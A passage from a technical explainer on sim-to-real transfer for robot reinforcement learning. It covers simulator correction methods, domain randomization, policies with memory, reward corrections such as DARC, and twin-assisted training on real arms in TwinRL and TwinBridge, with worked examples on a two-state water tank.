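4. The policy runs on the real robot without the correction, since the robot already has the flaws that the correction imitates.

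For example, if the simulator overestimates the motors' strength, the simulated robot can make a jump that the real one can't. The correction learns to weaken the leg commands until the simulated jump fails too, and the policy then has to adapt to weaker motors.

Gao and colleagues first used another simulator in place of reality. After one second of replay, body positions in the uncorrected simulator were off by 81 mm. The error was 78 mm with system identification, 68 mm with an output correction and 38 mm with the action correction. After a quarter of a second, the error was larger with the output correction (24 mm) than with no correction (20 mm).

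On the real G1, further training with the action correction reduced the position error from 61 to 50 mm for a kick, and from 159 to 112 mm for a balancing move that was not in the training data. These results cover only two movements, and the researchers did not test the rival methods on the robot. Two robots broke during data collection, and correcting all 23 joints would have required more than 400 recordings, so Gao and colleagues corrected only the four ankle joints, using 100 recordings.

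In *Contact-UAN*, Fey, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) corrected all 29 joints of a G1 with 6.5 minutes of walking data and no motion capture. The main difficulty was starting each replay correctly. In their simulator, raising the robot by 2 mm roughly halves the force between foot and ground. A replay that started with such an error would train the network to correct the bad start instead of the motors. The researchers therefore used the robot's joint and motion sensors to estimate the foot position that would produce the right force in the simulator. In a simulated test, this raised the share of runs in which the robot stayed up for 20 seconds from 50 to 97 per cent.

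On the real robot, policies trained with the correction followed commanded forces with 43 per cent less error and used 20 per cent less torque when running. However, Fey and colleagues trained these policies without the randomized robot parameters used for the uncorrected ones. Such randomization can make a policy cautious, so removing it may account for part of the improvement.

*QuadVerse* (2026), a simulation framework for four-legged robots, calibrates its ground model before training a motor correction. Otherwise the correction would absorb errors in the ground model, just as g absorbed the error in ℓ.

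Estimating a few physical parameters sometimes works better than learning a flexible correction. When Dao and Fern changed only six friction and armature values in the target, estimating those values worked nearly as well as training in the target itself. Neural corrections brought no improvement even in the best case, because they were much harder to fit. When the target had a spring, the neural corrections worked and parameter estimation failed. Dao and Fern then tied a real spring to a Go2 robot's leg and fitted a torque correction for the affected joint with less than five minutes of data. The original policy had drifted more than 2 metres off course and failed when walking sideways in one direction. After further training with the correction, the worst drift was about 0.4 metres.

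### What a twin should match

All these methods minimize some mismatch with the real system, but a smaller mismatch does not guarantee a better policy. Christoph Dann, Yishay Mansour and Mehryar Mohri compare four criteria for a good simulator in *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning*, from the strictest to the weakest:

| What must match | Requirement | Weakness |
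|---|---|---|
| Whole trajectories | Under every policy, rollouts in the twin have the same probabilities as real ones | Infeasible for large systems |
| Single steps | The next state has the right probabilities in every state and action that matters | Counts errors that don't affect the reward |
| The value of every policy | Every policy earns about the same return in both | Hard to check, since there are too many policies to run |
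| The optimal value | The best possible return is about the same in both | The best policies may be completely different |

They reserve the term "digital twin" for a simulator that meets the first criterion, so that an observer could not tell it from reality.

The optimal value is too weak a criterion for judging a twin. If somebody swaps the switch positions in the twin of the two-state tank, "off" heats the water and "heat" does not. The best return in the twin still matches the real tank's, but the agent learns to do the opposite of what the real tank needs.

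At the other extreme, matching everything wastes effort. Dann and colleagues give the example of a television that shows static in the background. A simulator without the static gets the trajectories wrong but the value of every policy right, provided the policy ignores the static. The Breakout agent's failure with a camera suggests that a neural network may not ignore it.

Dann and colleagues build their method on the value of every policy. They look for the simulator that solves

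min over simulators of [ max over policies π of | J_real(π) − J_twin(π) | ]

This *minimax* objective selects the simulator whose largest performance gap across policies is smallest. Suppose one simulator has gaps of 0, 0 and 9 for three policies, and another has a gap of 4 for each. The first is more accurate on average, but the objective selects the second, because training in the first might produce the policy whose performance it overestimates by 9. Regret is at most twice the largest gap, so it is at most 18 for the first simulator and 8 for the second.

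Nobody can try every policy on the real system, so the method uses an agent to find the simulator's errors. The agent acts in the real system and is rewarded at each step by the size of the simulator's prediction error, so it learns to reach situations that the simulator gets wrong. The method then retrains the simulator on data from these situations and repeats the cycle. The paper proves that the largest performance gap is at most γL times the largest total error that any policy can collect, where L measures how quickly the value changes from one state to another. The paper calls this a duality, but the theorem gives only an upper limit. The policy that collects the most error need not have the largest performance gap, because errors can cancel out or leave the reward unchanged.

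The experiments were simple, and all used other simulators in place of reality. In the first, an agent crossed a flat plane through a narrow gap with a strong wind. The initial data covered the gap poorly, and the method found and corrected the error there. The next test used five standard control problems with 3 to 23 state variables. In sensitive regions, such as where a foot meets the ground, prediction errors were lower than with ordinary fitting by a factor of 1.55 to 2.20. For a pendulum, however, the average error over all regions rose from 0.055 to 0.076. The comparison favoured the new method, because the ordinary fit used only initial data chosen to under-represent the sensitive regions, while the new method could collect more data.

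A third experiment gave both methods a million steps in the "real" environment. The researchers then used SAC to train new policies entirely inside the resulting simulators. Policies trained in the minimax simulators came close to the best possible return on all four tasks, which included balancing a pole on a cart, while those trained in simulators fitted the ordinary way to a reward-seeking agent's data failed on three. This supports the central idea, but a million steps would take more than five hours on a machine that makes 50 decisions a second. An agent that spent those hours seeking out situations that the simulator predicts badly could damage the machine.

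### How much accuracy is worth buying

Careful identification has improved results on several real machines. *Trajectory-based actuator identification via differentiable simulation* (2026) reports that fitting a motor model to recorded motion nearly halved its error relative to a model from a test stand. A walking policy trained with the fitted model carried the robot 1.64 metres, compared with 1.12 metres for one trained with the simulator's default settings, and the robot's average rotation off course fell from 109 to 27 degrees. In *KlaskTron*, policies trained with the learned motor model and no randomization worked on the real machine, while policies trained with ideal motors and randomization failed.

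Morgenstein, Masetty and colleagues (2026), in *Too Much of a Good Thing*, argue that the pursuit of accuracy can also cause problems. One reason they give is that parameters identified for one simulator may not suit another, so a team that has spent months on one twin would find it hard to switch simulators, even to one with better tools for reinforcement learning.

Their other reason concerns exploration. A humanoid's policy usually sets a target angle for each joint, and a controller applies a torque equal to the joint's distance from the target times a constant called the gain. Early in training, the targets are largely random. Making a robot c times larger in every dimension increases the gain needed to hold it up by a factor of c⁴, but increases the motors' maximum torque by only c³. A robot twice the size therefore reaches its torque limits at half the distance from the target. In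 an accurate twin of a large robot, random exploration keeps hitting these limits and the agent learns slowly. Lower gains make learning easier, but the policy transfers badly to the real robot.

The researchers avoided this conflict on Apollo, a large humanoid made by Apptronik, where most of them work. They first trained a walking policy in a simplified model with low gains and no joint friction, delays or torque limits. At the same time, a second network learned to predict the robot's next pose. They then trained a new policy in a carefully identified twin, rewarding it for following the predicted poses, and ran it on Apollo with no further training.

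The case shows that an agent can discover a behaviour in a crude model. It is weak evidence that accuracy impedes learning, because Morgenstein and colleagues report no measured comparison with a policy trained in the accurate twin from the start. It also doesn't show that engineers can skip identification. The final policy was trained in the identified twin, and the researchers credit extensive identification for its reliable transfer.

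The value of a further measurement depends on whether it could change the policy. In the two-state tank, the best policy changes only when the probability of staying warm crosses 0.6. If engineers know that this probability is between 0.7 and 0.9, measuring it more precisely would make the predicted return more accurate but wouldn't change the policy. If they know only that it is between 0.5 and 0.7, the measurement could determine which policy is best. Similarly, Fey and colleagues note that simple motor models may be enough for a robot's slow movements, whereas running, jumping and landing depend on accurate forces.

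## Training policies that tolerate errors in the twin

Measurements rarely determine every parameter of a twin, and some parameters change while the machine runs, as when a dry floor gets wet. Engineers can therefore use domain randomization, which means training the policy in many versions of the twin.

The idea of training policies to tolerate a simulator's errors is older than deep learning. Muratore, Ramos and colleagues (2021), in *Robot Learning from Randomized Simulations*, trace it to Jakobi and colleagues, who in 1995 added random noise to a simulated robot's sensors and motors during training. This was arguably the first transfer of a controller from simulation to a real robot. Newer methods mostly vary the simulator's parameters.

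### Domain randomization step by step

1. Engineers choose the parameters to vary. For balancing a pendulum, its length matters a great deal, whereas the mass of an ideal rolling ball has no effect on its motion. Muratore and colleagues recommend starting with a few important parameters. They also suggest including a visible one, such as an object's size, so that a person can check that the simulator applies the values.
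2. The engineers choose a range or a probability distribution for each parameter.
3. At the start of each rollout, the software draws new values and sets up the twin with them. The policy does not receive these values.
4. The learning algorithm updates the policy as usual.

*SSR* (2026), which trains a humanoid to cross varied terrain, uses these ranges among others:

| Parameter | Range |
|---|---|
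| Mass added to the body | −2 to 12.5 kg |
| Shift of the body's centre of mass | Up to 10 cm |
| Motor strength | 80 to 120 per cent of the default |
| Ground friction coefficient | 0.2 to 1.25 |
| Delay before an action takes effect | 0 to 2 control steps |
| Error in the camera's angle | Up to 1 degree |

Training looks for the policy with the highest average return, where J(π, ξ) is again the return of policy π in the version with parameters ξ:

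max over π of E[ J(π, ξ) ], with ξ drawn from p(ξ)

The distribution p(ξ) is the engineers' choice. Fresh draws also reduce the simulation optimization bias.

Most researchers draw new parameter values once per rollout, as *Humanoid SRL* (2026) does for a humanoid with extra limbs. Drawing them at every time step can make the simulated physics inconsistent. For example, if the sizes of stacked cubes changed while their positions stayed fixed, the cubes would overlap or lose contact. *Physical AI* recommends redrawing each parameter as often as it varies in reality. A robot's mass would then stay the same during a rollout, while the wind could change.

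Drawing parameters independently can also produce impossible combinations. Static friction is at least as strong as sliding friction, but independent draws may make it weaker. The robot simulator Isaac Lab then lowers the sliding value to match the static one, so the two are equal in too many versions of the twin. *Autonomous Trail Racing with a Bicycle Robot* (2026) describes a corrected method that covers the possible combinations more evenly.

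### The average case and the worst case

Suppose engineers know only that a warm two-state tank stays warm with a probability between 0.5 and 0.9 when the heater is off. From a warm start, heating only when the tank is cold earns between 5.31 and 8.75, and 6.87 on average over the range. Heating all the time earns 6.00 whatever the probability. Domain randomization therefore favours heating only when the tank is cold.

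*Robust training* maximizes the return in the worst version instead:

max over π of [ min over ξ of J(π, ξ) ]

This objective favours constant heating, which scores 6.00 against 5.31. If the real tank is well insulated, which has a probability of 0.9, this caution lowers the return by 2.75.

Other objectives fall between these two. EPOpt, a 2017 algorithm, maximizes the *conditional value at risk*, the average over a chosen share of the worst cases. If that share were a quarter, the tank's worst cases would be the probabilities from 0.5 to 0.6. Heating only when cold averages 5.65 over that range, so constant heating would still be the better policy. *What Transfers in Robot Learning?* (2026) also describes robust adversarial reinforcement learning, in which a second agent learns to apply forces that destabilize the robot.

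The worst-case objective depends entirely on the most extreme version that the engineers include, however unlikely it is. The average, by contrast, gives rare conditions little weight, so a policy that fails on every wet floor can still have a high average if few of the simulated floors are wet. *Physical AI* therefore recommends also reporting results for groups of conditions.

### Ranges that are too wide or too narrow

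A range can contain the real system and still be too wide. These are the results for three cases of the two-state tank, with probabilities drawn evenly from the range:

| Range in training | Real probability of staying warm | Learned policy | Return on the real tank | Best possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 to 0.9 | 0.8 | Heat only when cold | 7.69 | 7.69 |
| 0.1 to 0.9 | 0.8 | Always heat | 6.00 | 7.69 |
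| 0.7 to 0.9 | 0.5 | Heat only when cold | 5.31 | 6.00 |

In the second case, so many versions of the tank are badly insulated that constant heating is the best compromise, although it wastes electricity on the real tank. In the third, the range is too narrow to include the real tank, and the policy turns the heater off when it should be on.

Wide ranges can also slow learning. In *Closing the Sim-to-Real Loop*, Chebotar, Handa and colleagues (2018) trained a simulated robot arm to open a drawer while varying the cabinet's position from side to side. The arm learned to open the drawer when the standard deviation was 2 cm, but with larger ones, up to 10 cm, it only reached the handle. The policy had the information it needed, because the handle's position was an input, but it trained for only 200 rounds of PPO, and more training might have helped. In another task, swinging a peg on a rope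 into a hole, a wide distribution included pegs too large for the hole and ropes too short to reach it, and no policy could learn anything useful from those versions.

One remedy for slow learning is *automatic domain randomization*, which starts with narrow ranges and widens each one when the policy performs well enough. OpenAI used it to train a robot hand that manipulated a real Rubik's Cube.

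Measuring the system can be more effective than widening the ranges. Rizvi and Tomar (2026), in *How Should a Simulation-to-Reality Transfer Budget Be Spent?*, compared the two on a simulated pendulum, with a second simulator in place of the real one. The "real" pendulum had a mass of 2.0 and a length of 1.5, while the initial guess was 1.0 for both. Returns in this task are negative, so values closer to zero are better:

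| Training | Return on the "real" pendulum |
|---|---|
| At the initial guess | −771 |
| Mass and length drawn from 0.3 to 3.0 | −749 |
| At values estimated from 10 noisy rollouts | −344 |
| At values estimated from 50 noisy rollouts | −337 |

Training over the wide range of parameters, which included the true values, was not significantly better than training with the wrong guess. After the parameters were measured, varying them by up to 50 per cent around the estimate during training lowered the return by 165 to 198.

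The setup of the comparison favoured measurement, because the two simulators used the same equations and only two numbers were unknown. Estimating a mass and a length cannot correct for play in a gear or a delay that the simulator leaves out. All policies also trained for the same 75,000 steps, which may be too few for a wide range of randomized values. Rizvi and Tomar acknowledge both limits and recommend measuring whatever can be measured and randomizing the rest.

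Experience with legged robots supports this order. *What Transfers in Robot Learning?* reports that randomization alone was not enough for a four-legged robot. Researchers first had to improve the motor model, and then randomized only what remained uncertain.

The benefit also depends on which parameter is randomized. In *GzDRL* (2026), a simulated quadrotor balanced a pole. Policies trained with varied mass, inertia and motor response averaged 643 over 1,000 varied test runs, compared with 440 for policies trained with fixed values. For the bicycle robot, however, randomizing the motor controller's gains brought no clear benefit and did not improve success in the real world. Starting the bicycle at random speeds helped a great deal, but this was because some runs began with the bicycle already rolling, so the agent discovered stable riding almost at once.

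### Fitting the ranges to real rollouts

Engineers can use data from the real system to choose the ranges. Chebotar and colleagues did this in 2018 with an algorithm called SimOpt:

1. It trains a policy with parameters drawn from an initial normal distribution.
2. The policy runs on the real robot three times.
3. The same policy runs in the simulator with 9,600 parameter draws. For each draw, the algorithm measures how far the simulated observations are from the real ones.
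4. The algorithm moves the distribution towards the draws with the smallest mismatch, then continues training the policy.

With p_φ for the distribution, D for the mismatch and τ for the observations recorded in a rollout, the update in step 4 solves

min over φ of E[ D(τ_ξ, τ_real) ], with ξ drawn from p_φ

subject to a limit on how much the distribution may change at once. The limit matters because the real rollouts come from a policy trained on the old distribution. They may say little about parameters far outside it.

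At first, the real robot missed the hole with the swinging peg. After two rounds, which used six real rollouts in total, it succeeded in 18 of 20 trials. In the drawer task, a real arm opened the drawer in all 20 trials after one round. Chebotar and colleagues did not report success rates on the robots for the initial policies, or for a policy trained only on the best-fitting set of parameters.

That second comparison would have been informative, because nothing in the objective keeps the distribution wide. The average mismatch is smallest when all the probability is on the best-fitting parameters, so if the updates continued long enough on the same rollouts, SimOpt would become ordinary system identification. In practice, the limited updates and early stopping preserve some variety in the parameters.

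Another approach, Bayesian domain randomization, searches for the randomization ranges that produce the highest return on the real system, without considering the mismatch. Each set of ranges it tries requires training a policy and testing it on the real system. *BayRnTune* (Huang, Sontakke and colleagues, 2023) reduces the training by starting each policy from an earlier one, but it was tested only in simulation.

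A more recent method infers a probability distribution over simulation parameters from a single real rollout. *Posterior-driven Heuristic Support Adaptation in a Probabilistic Treatment of Real2Sim2Real* (Kamaras, Innes and Ramamoorthy, 2025) applies it to a robot that whips a flexible cord of unknown length and stiffness to knock the top cube off a stack. A neural network learns from simulated rollouts to estimate which lengths and stiffnesses could have produced each one. Given the real rollout, the network outputs a probability distribution over the cord's length and stiffness, called the *posterior*. The robot's final policy then trains with parameters drawn from this posterior.

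If the true stiffness lies outside the initial range, the network cannot infer it. The posterior then concentrates at the nearest edge, which can look like a confident estimate. When this happens, Kamaras and colleagues extend the range in that direction and repeat the inference. Starting with the widest possible range would waste computing time on failed runs, because the simulation breaks down when the cord is too soft. In their tests with real cords, extending the range this way gave finer estimates of length and stiffness, and the resulting policies were more robust.

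### How memory helps

If the twin's parameters vary over a wide range during training, a policy without memory has to use a single compromise behavior for all of them. A policy that receives recent observations and actions can infer how the system behaves and adjust.

Suppose half of all two-state tanks stay warm with probability 0.9 when the heater is off, and the other half with probability 0.3. The best policy that sees only the current state heats when the tank is cold and switches off when it is warm, which earns 6.46 on average from a warm start. A policy with memory can first test the tank by switching the heater off for one minute. If the tank stays warm, the policy continues to heat only when the tank is cold. If the tank turns cold, the policy heats all the time from then on. This earns 6.87 on average. The test is sometimes wrong, because a well-insulated tank can also turn cold,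 and it lowers the earnings on badly insulated tanks. A policy that knew the type of tank from the start would earn 7.38.

An agent with memory can learn to run such a test without being programmed to, if testing raises the average return during randomized training.

### When randomization is enough

Chen, Hu and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-real Transfer*, proved limits on the regret of a policy trained only with domain randomization. In their setting, the simulator has M versions. Each rollout uses one of them, drawn at random, for H steps. Their results rest on these assumptions:

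- The real system is exactly one of the versions.
- In every version, the agent can get from any state to any other within D steps on average, if it acts suitably.
- Training finds the policy with the highest average return among all policies with memory.

The regret is then at most a constant times

D √( M³ H log(MH) )

Apart from the logarithm, this limit on total regret grows with the square root of H. If a run lasts 100 times as long, the limit is about ten times as large, so the limit on regret per step falls to about a tenth. Chen and colleagues also proved that no policy can avoid regret of order √(DMH) in the worst case.

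The limit is much lower if any two versions differ clearly in at least one state and action. The agent can then find out which version it is in by trying those actions in those states, and act optimally afterwards, so the regret grows only with the cube of the logarithm of H.

The proof starts with a hand-designed policy that explores the system and whose return in any version is at most C below the best policy's. This shortfall is called regret, and its total over all M versions is at most MC. The policy from domain randomization has at least as high an average return, so its total regret is also at most MC. Regret is never negative, so the regret in any single version, including the real one, is at most MC.

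By the same argument, a wide range weakens the guarantee. With more versions, the real one counts for less in the average, so the policy can lose more in it. When parameters vary continuously, Chen and colleagues' limit divides by the probability of drawing a version close to the real one. They must also assume that a policy's return changes smoothly between neighbouring versions.

Two of the assumptions often fail on real machines. One is that the real robot matches one of the simulated versions. If every version leaves out the battery, none of them matches and the theorem does not apply. The other is that the agent can get back from any state. A robot that breaks during its first test cannot use what the test revealed. Chen and colleagues showed that without this second assumption, regret can grow in proportion to H, as it can for a policy that never learns anything about the system.

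The guarantee also helps little with short tasks. Kamaras and colleagues note that whipping a cord takes less than ten seconds, which is too short for a policy to adapt during the motion, so their method estimates the cord's physical properties before training the final policy.

### Memory on a real robot arm

In *Can Context Bridge the Reality Gap?* (2025), Iannotta, Yang and colleagues tested policies with and without memory on a Franka Panda arm that pushed a box to a target. They trained all policies with SAC and domain randomization in a digital twin of the arm. For the policies with memory, a second network summarized recent states and actions in a few numbers, which the policy received along with the current state.

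The researchers trained this second network in three ways: to estimate the true simulator parameters, to help another network predict the next state, or to improve the policy's return directly. They then ran each policy 60 times on the real arm, using boxes of different weights on three surfaces, and repeated the training three times. In a harder version of the task, the boxes were also heavier on one side. A push counted as a success if the box ended within 3 cm of the target:

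| Policy | Success with varied mass and friction | Success with uneven boxes too |
|---|---|---|
| No memory | 69% | 32% |
| Memory, trained to estimate parameters | 71% | 33% |
| Memory, trained to help predict the next state | 78% | 48% |
| Memory, trained to improve the return | 78% | 31% |

Memory can therefore help on a real robot, but the benefit depends on how the network learns to use it. On the uneven boxes, two of the three methods did about as well as no memory, so the paper's abstract is too favourable when it reports an advantage in all settings. The most successful method is also not strictly model-free, because its training includes a network that predicts the effects of actions, although the policy never uses those predictions.

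Although the learning rule uses simulated and real experience in the same way, a policy with memory may behave differently on the real system because it responds to cues about how its surroundings behave, and these cues may differ from those in the twin. If a real box slides in a way that no simulated box did, the second network still produces a summary, which may be wrong. The policy acts on this summary and may push the box differently than it ever did in the twin.

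The best method's success rate fell from 99 per cent in simulation to 78 per cent on the arm, and from 78 to 48 per cent with uneven boxes. The experiment does not show how much of this loss came from misread cues. The policy without memory lost more, so memory did not make the transfer worse overall.

### Making the gripper softer

Engineers can also change the machine so that a policy's mistakes do less damage. Hughes (2026), in *Sim-to-real transfer for manipulation with zero-shot embodiment augmentation*, tested this on a robot that picks up objects. The policy trained with domain randomization in a simulator with rigid parts, and at first the simulated and real grippers were both rigid. For deployment, Hughes replaced the rigid gripper with a compliant one, which gives way under force, without training the policy further.

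With the table 6 mm higher than expected, the results were:

| Gripper | Successful lifts | Safety stops |
|---|---|---|
| Rigid | 36.7% | 53.3% |
| Compliant | 63.3% | 16.7% |

A likely explanation is that a rigid gripper hits a raised table hard enough to trigger a safety stop, while a compliant one bends and can continue the grasp. All four percentages would fit 30 attempts per gripper, which would mean 19 lifts instead of 11. With so few attempts, the size of the improvement would be uncertain. Compliance generally improved performance and safety across other disturbances and unfamiliar objects, but not in every case.

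The policy had trained with a rigid gripper, so switching to a compliant one made the simulator less accurate. Performance still improved, because the compliant gripper reduced the consequences of small position errors. A few millimetres of give can absorb such errors, but would not help a policy that reached for the wrong object.

A software controller can have a similar effect by letting the arm yield when it meets resistance. *TDC* (2026) points out that such controllers usually yield equally in all directions and by a fixed amount. That is a drawback for tasks like inserting a peg, where the arm should yield sideways but push firmly along the hole. In TDC's method, the policy predicts the direction in which the robot should apply force, and a person sets the strength.

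## Combining experience from the twin and the real system

Engineers can also let the agent keep learning on the real system after training in the twin. Real experience has no fidelity gap but is slow to collect, so the problem is how to combine a little of it with a lot of experience from the twin.

### Continued training on the real system

The simplest method is *fine-tuning*. Engineers install the twin-trained policy on the real system, usually together with the value estimates, and keep the learning algorithm running. Performance often gets worse before it gets better.

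The two-state tank shows one reason. With the heater off, a warm tank stays warm with probability 0.9 in the twin and 0.5 in reality. After training in the twin, Q-learning estimates a return of 8.48 for heating a cold tank and 7.63 for leaving the heater off. No policy earns more than 6.00 on the real tank, so both estimates are too high, but the agent lowers an estimate only when it takes that action. As it heats the real tank, the estimate for heating can fall below 7.63. Leaving the heater off then looks better because the agent has rarely tried it on the real tank when cold. The agent stops heating the cold tank until the estimate for leaving the heater off has fallen too, a mistake the twin-trained policy never made.

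### Twin records in a shared replay buffer

An off-policy method such as SAC can learn from both sources at once, drawing part of each batch from real records and part from twin records. The critic then minimizes

α × (mean squared error on twin records) + (1 − α) × (mean squared error on real records)

where α is the weight on the twin. The twin records reduce the effect of chance in a small real sample, but they also pull the estimates towards the twin's physics. For a warm tank with the heater off, the agent learns the values of a tank that stays warm with probability 0.9α + 0.5(1 − α). At α = 0.5, that is 0.7. Switching off a warm tank pays only if the probability is above 0.6, so any α above 0.25 produces the wrong policy for the real tank. Collecting more real data doesn't help if α stays the same.

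*Simulation-aided Reinforcement Learning with Control Variates* (Hemo, Sefi and colleagues, 2026) measured this trade-off on a humanoid. In all the tests, the "real" system was also a simulation, and the twin was a version of it with altered physics. When real records were scarce, a weight of 0.8 on the twin gave better value estimates than real data alone, but as the real data grew, the error of these estimates levelled off above that of real data alone. A weight of 0.2 made little difference either way.

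Their alternative uses the twin only to correct for chance in the real sample. Suppose 50 minutes on a real tank earn an average reward of 0.50. Engineers reset the twin to the state at the start of each of those minutes and repeat the same action, and the twin's average is 0.62. They then run the twin for a million minutes, weighted so that each situation counts as often as it occurs on the real tank, and get 0.66. The corrected estimate is

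0.50 − (0.62 − 0.66) = 0.54

The twin's results are too high, but this raises both of its averages and largely cancels out in the difference between them. The difference of 0.04 indicates that the 50 minutes contained more unfavourable situations than usual. Statisticians call the twin's result a *control variate*. Hemo and colleagues apply the same correction to the critic's squared errors, scaled by a factor that shrinks when the twin's errors are poorly correlated with the real ones. A bad twin then makes the correction less useful but does not bias the result.

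Policies were pre-trained in simulation and fine-tuned with this method. For a four-legged robot, the method did about as well as ordinary mixing when the twin was slightly or moderately wrong, and clearly better when the twin was very wrong. For a two-legged walker with a very wrong twin, it tied for best with a method that discards twin records whose values look implausible. The correction requires engineers to be able to reset the twin to any state the real system has visited, which they cannot do if the sensors miss part of the state, such as the temperature of a tank's steel wall.

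### Classifiers that distinguish twin data from real data

Another way to limit the damage from twin records is to lower the reward wherever the twin behaves unlike the real system. Eysenbach, Chaudhari and colleagues (2020), in *Off-Dynamics Reinforcement Learning*, do this with an algorithm called DARC. The agent trains in the twin and receives r + Δr, where

Δr = log [ p_real(s′ | s, a) / p_twin(s′ | s, a) ]

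The correction is negative for transitions that are more likely in the twin than in reality. Nobody knows these probabilities for a complicated machine, so DARC estimates the ratio with two *classifiers*, networks that estimate the probability that a record came from the real system. One receives the state, the action and the next state. The other receives only the state and the action. The correction is the difference between their log-odds:

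Δr = log-odds(real | s, a, s′) − log-odds(real | s, a)

Suppose the data contain 1,000 real minutes and 10,000 twin minutes that start with a warm tank and the heater off. The tank stays warm in 500 of the real minutes and 9,000 of the twin minutes. For a minute in which the tank stays warm, the first classifier's log-odds that the record is real are log(500/9,000) = −2.89, and the second's are log(1,000/10,000) = −2.30. The difference is −0.59, which equals log(0.5/0.9). With the first classifier alone, the penalty would be far too large, because it would also reflect the larger number of twin records. In Eysenbach and colleagues' tests, leaving out the second classifier made the results considerably worse.

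If the tank turns cold, the correction is log(0.5/0.1) = +1.61. The average correction over many minutes in the twin is 0.9 × (−0.59) + 0.1 × 1.61 = −0.37. This lowers the reward for switching off a warm tank from 0.9 to 0.53 a minute, which is less than the 0.6 for heating. The agent therefore learns to heat all the time, which is the best policy for the real tank.

The correction's effect on the policy depends on the scale of the reward. If engineers multiplied all rewards by ten, the correction would still average −0.37, which would be too small to change the policy.

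DARC also cannot help with a twin that is too pessimistic. Suppose the probability of staying warm after switching off is 0.5 in the twin and 0.9 in reality. The average correction for switching off is then −0.51, so the agent avoids an action that would work better in reality than in the twin. The average correction can never be positive, whichever way the twin is wrong. DARC's guarantee therefore assumes that the best policy for the real system earns about as much in the twin.

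Eysenbach and colleagues tested DARC on four tasks, again with a second simulator standing in for the real system. In three of them, a robot's joint worked in the twin but not in the second simulator. In the fourth, the twin lacked an obstacle that the second simulator had. On three of the four tasks, DARC did at least as well as training directly in the second simulator, with 5 to 10 times less experience there. Ordinary fine-tuning matched DARC on two tasks.

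The correction can also measure simulator exploitation. For a robot arm with a broken joint, the researchers first trained the policy in the twin for 100,000 steps without adding the correction to the reward. The correction's value fell steadily, which suggests that the policy relied more and more on the joint that was broken in the "real" arm. After they added the correction to the reward, its value rose back to about zero.

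DARC needs some randomness in the twin, because if both the twin and the real system are deterministic, even a tiny prediction error makes the ratio zero or infinite. Eysenbach and colleagues suggest adding noise to the twin or using several different twins. Engineers can also calculate the ratio without acting on it. *Completion-Aware Cross-Fidelity Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Line Bus Holding* (2026), a study of how long buses should wait at stops, uses the ratio only to diagnose the mismatch between simulated and logged journeys.

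### TwinRL

The experiments above used simulations in place of real machines. *TwinRL* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, February 2026) combined a twin with training on a physical robot arm. The arm's four tasks were putting a banana on a plate, inserting each of two kinds of block into a board, and wiping a whiteboard. Its policy was a vision-language-action model, a network that receives camera images and a written instruction and outputs movements.

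The researchers first studied how the starting policy limits later learning. They divided the workspace for a block-insertion task into two regions and recorded 30 human demonstrations in one of them. A policy trained to imitate these demonstrations never succeeded in the other region. After about two hours of reinforcement learning on the real arm in that region, the robot still didn't succeed reliably, because an agent that almost never succeeds gets almost no reward to learn from.

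When Xu and colleagues added 30 demonstrations generated in a twin of the unseen region, the imitating policy succeeded there in 62.5 per cent of attempts, before any reinforcement learning. This shows that the starting policy needs some experience of the whole workspace. The researchers did not record 30 real demonstrations in that region, so the result cannot be used to compare twin demonstrations with real ones. Success was lower in a later test with a hexagonal block, where 30 twin demonstrations in each region gave 30 per cent success in the region without real demonstrations. Doubling the number of twin demonstrations in that region raised success there to 70 per cent.

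Each twin took about 15 minutes to build from a one-minute phone video, including computing time. The twin moves objects by setting their position and angle in every frame. It has simplified collision shapes but does not simulate contact forces, so a demonstration in the twin shows a block moving into its slot but not how friction can twist the block on the way. On the real arm, friction with the board caused some of the failed insertions.

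Training has three stages:

1. The policy imitates 30 real demonstrations and 90 from the twin, 30 of which cover the region without real ones.
2. The policy practises in parallel copies of the twin, with a reinforcement learning objective and a term that keeps it close to the demonstrations. The resulting rollouts go into the replay buffer for the real robot.
3. Reinforcement learning continues on the real arm, and a person takes over when necessary. The twin identifies starting positions from which the policy often fails, and real practice concentrates on those.

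The success rates of all the methods they compared dropped at the start of real training. Xu and colleagues attribute the drop to a change in the data. Demonstrations mostly show success, while reinforcement learning needs records of trial and error to estimate values. TwinRL's success rate dropped least and recovered fastest, which they credit to the twin rollouts in the buffer. The mix of rollouts mattered, as a test on the hexagonal block showed:

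| Twin rollouts in the buffer | Real training steps | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5,000 | 90% |
| 20 successful | 3,500 | 100% |
| 30 successful | 4,000 | 90% |
| 20 successful, 20 failed | 4,500 | 90% |
| 20 successful, 40 failed | 7,000 | 70% |

Xu and colleagues had expected failed rollouts to help. They suggest that failures in the twin were often random and unlike those on the real arm. The twin's lack of contact forces may be part of the reason, since a block cannot jam there as it does in reality.

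TwinRL reached nearly 100 per cent success in both regions after about 20 minutes on the robot, at least 30 per cent faster than earlier methods. This time excludes the demonstrations and the first two stages. Timing stopped when the robot succeeded ten times in a row without help, which a policy that succeeds 90 per cent of the time would do in about a third of sets of ten attempts. In the final evaluation, with 50 rollouts per region for each task, average success was 95 per cent. The earlier methods had no twin data, so the comparison shows the value of the whole procedure, not of any one stage.

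### TwinBridge and the transfer of rewards

A real robot also needs a reward, and a camera image doesn't show whether a tube is firmly gripped. Many real-robot experiments therefore reward only the completed task, so it is hard to tell which earlier actions helped. *TwinBridge* (Sun, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) transfers both the policy and the reward from the twin.

Their twin simulates physics, so the software can check whether the gripper is touching a tube, whether the tube is aligned and how far it has gone in. It uses this privileged information to label simulated images with completed steps and progress. A network learns to predict the labels from these images and from a small number of real images that people have labelled. On the real robot, the network's predictions determine the reward. Each step earns credit only once and in the correct order, and further progress counts only if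 it exceeds the best so far. Otherwise the agent could collect reward by repeatedly pulling a tube out and pushing it back in.

Sun and colleagues tested TwinBridge on five laboratory tasks, including loading a centrifuge tube and using a pipette, with at most 25 minutes of real training per task. People could intervene during training, as with TwinRL. These are the average success rates over the last ten training runs of each task:

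| Method | Policy from the twin | Reward from the twin | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| TwinBridge | Yes | Yes | 98% |
| TwinBridge without the twin-trained policy | No | Yes | 92% |
| HIL-ConRFT, rewarded only for the final outcome | No | No | 44% |

Most of the gain in final success came from the reward. The twin-trained policy added only three successes in 50 runs, but it made learning faster. For picking up a tube, success reached 80 per cent after 3.9 minutes with the policy and 9.2 minutes without it.

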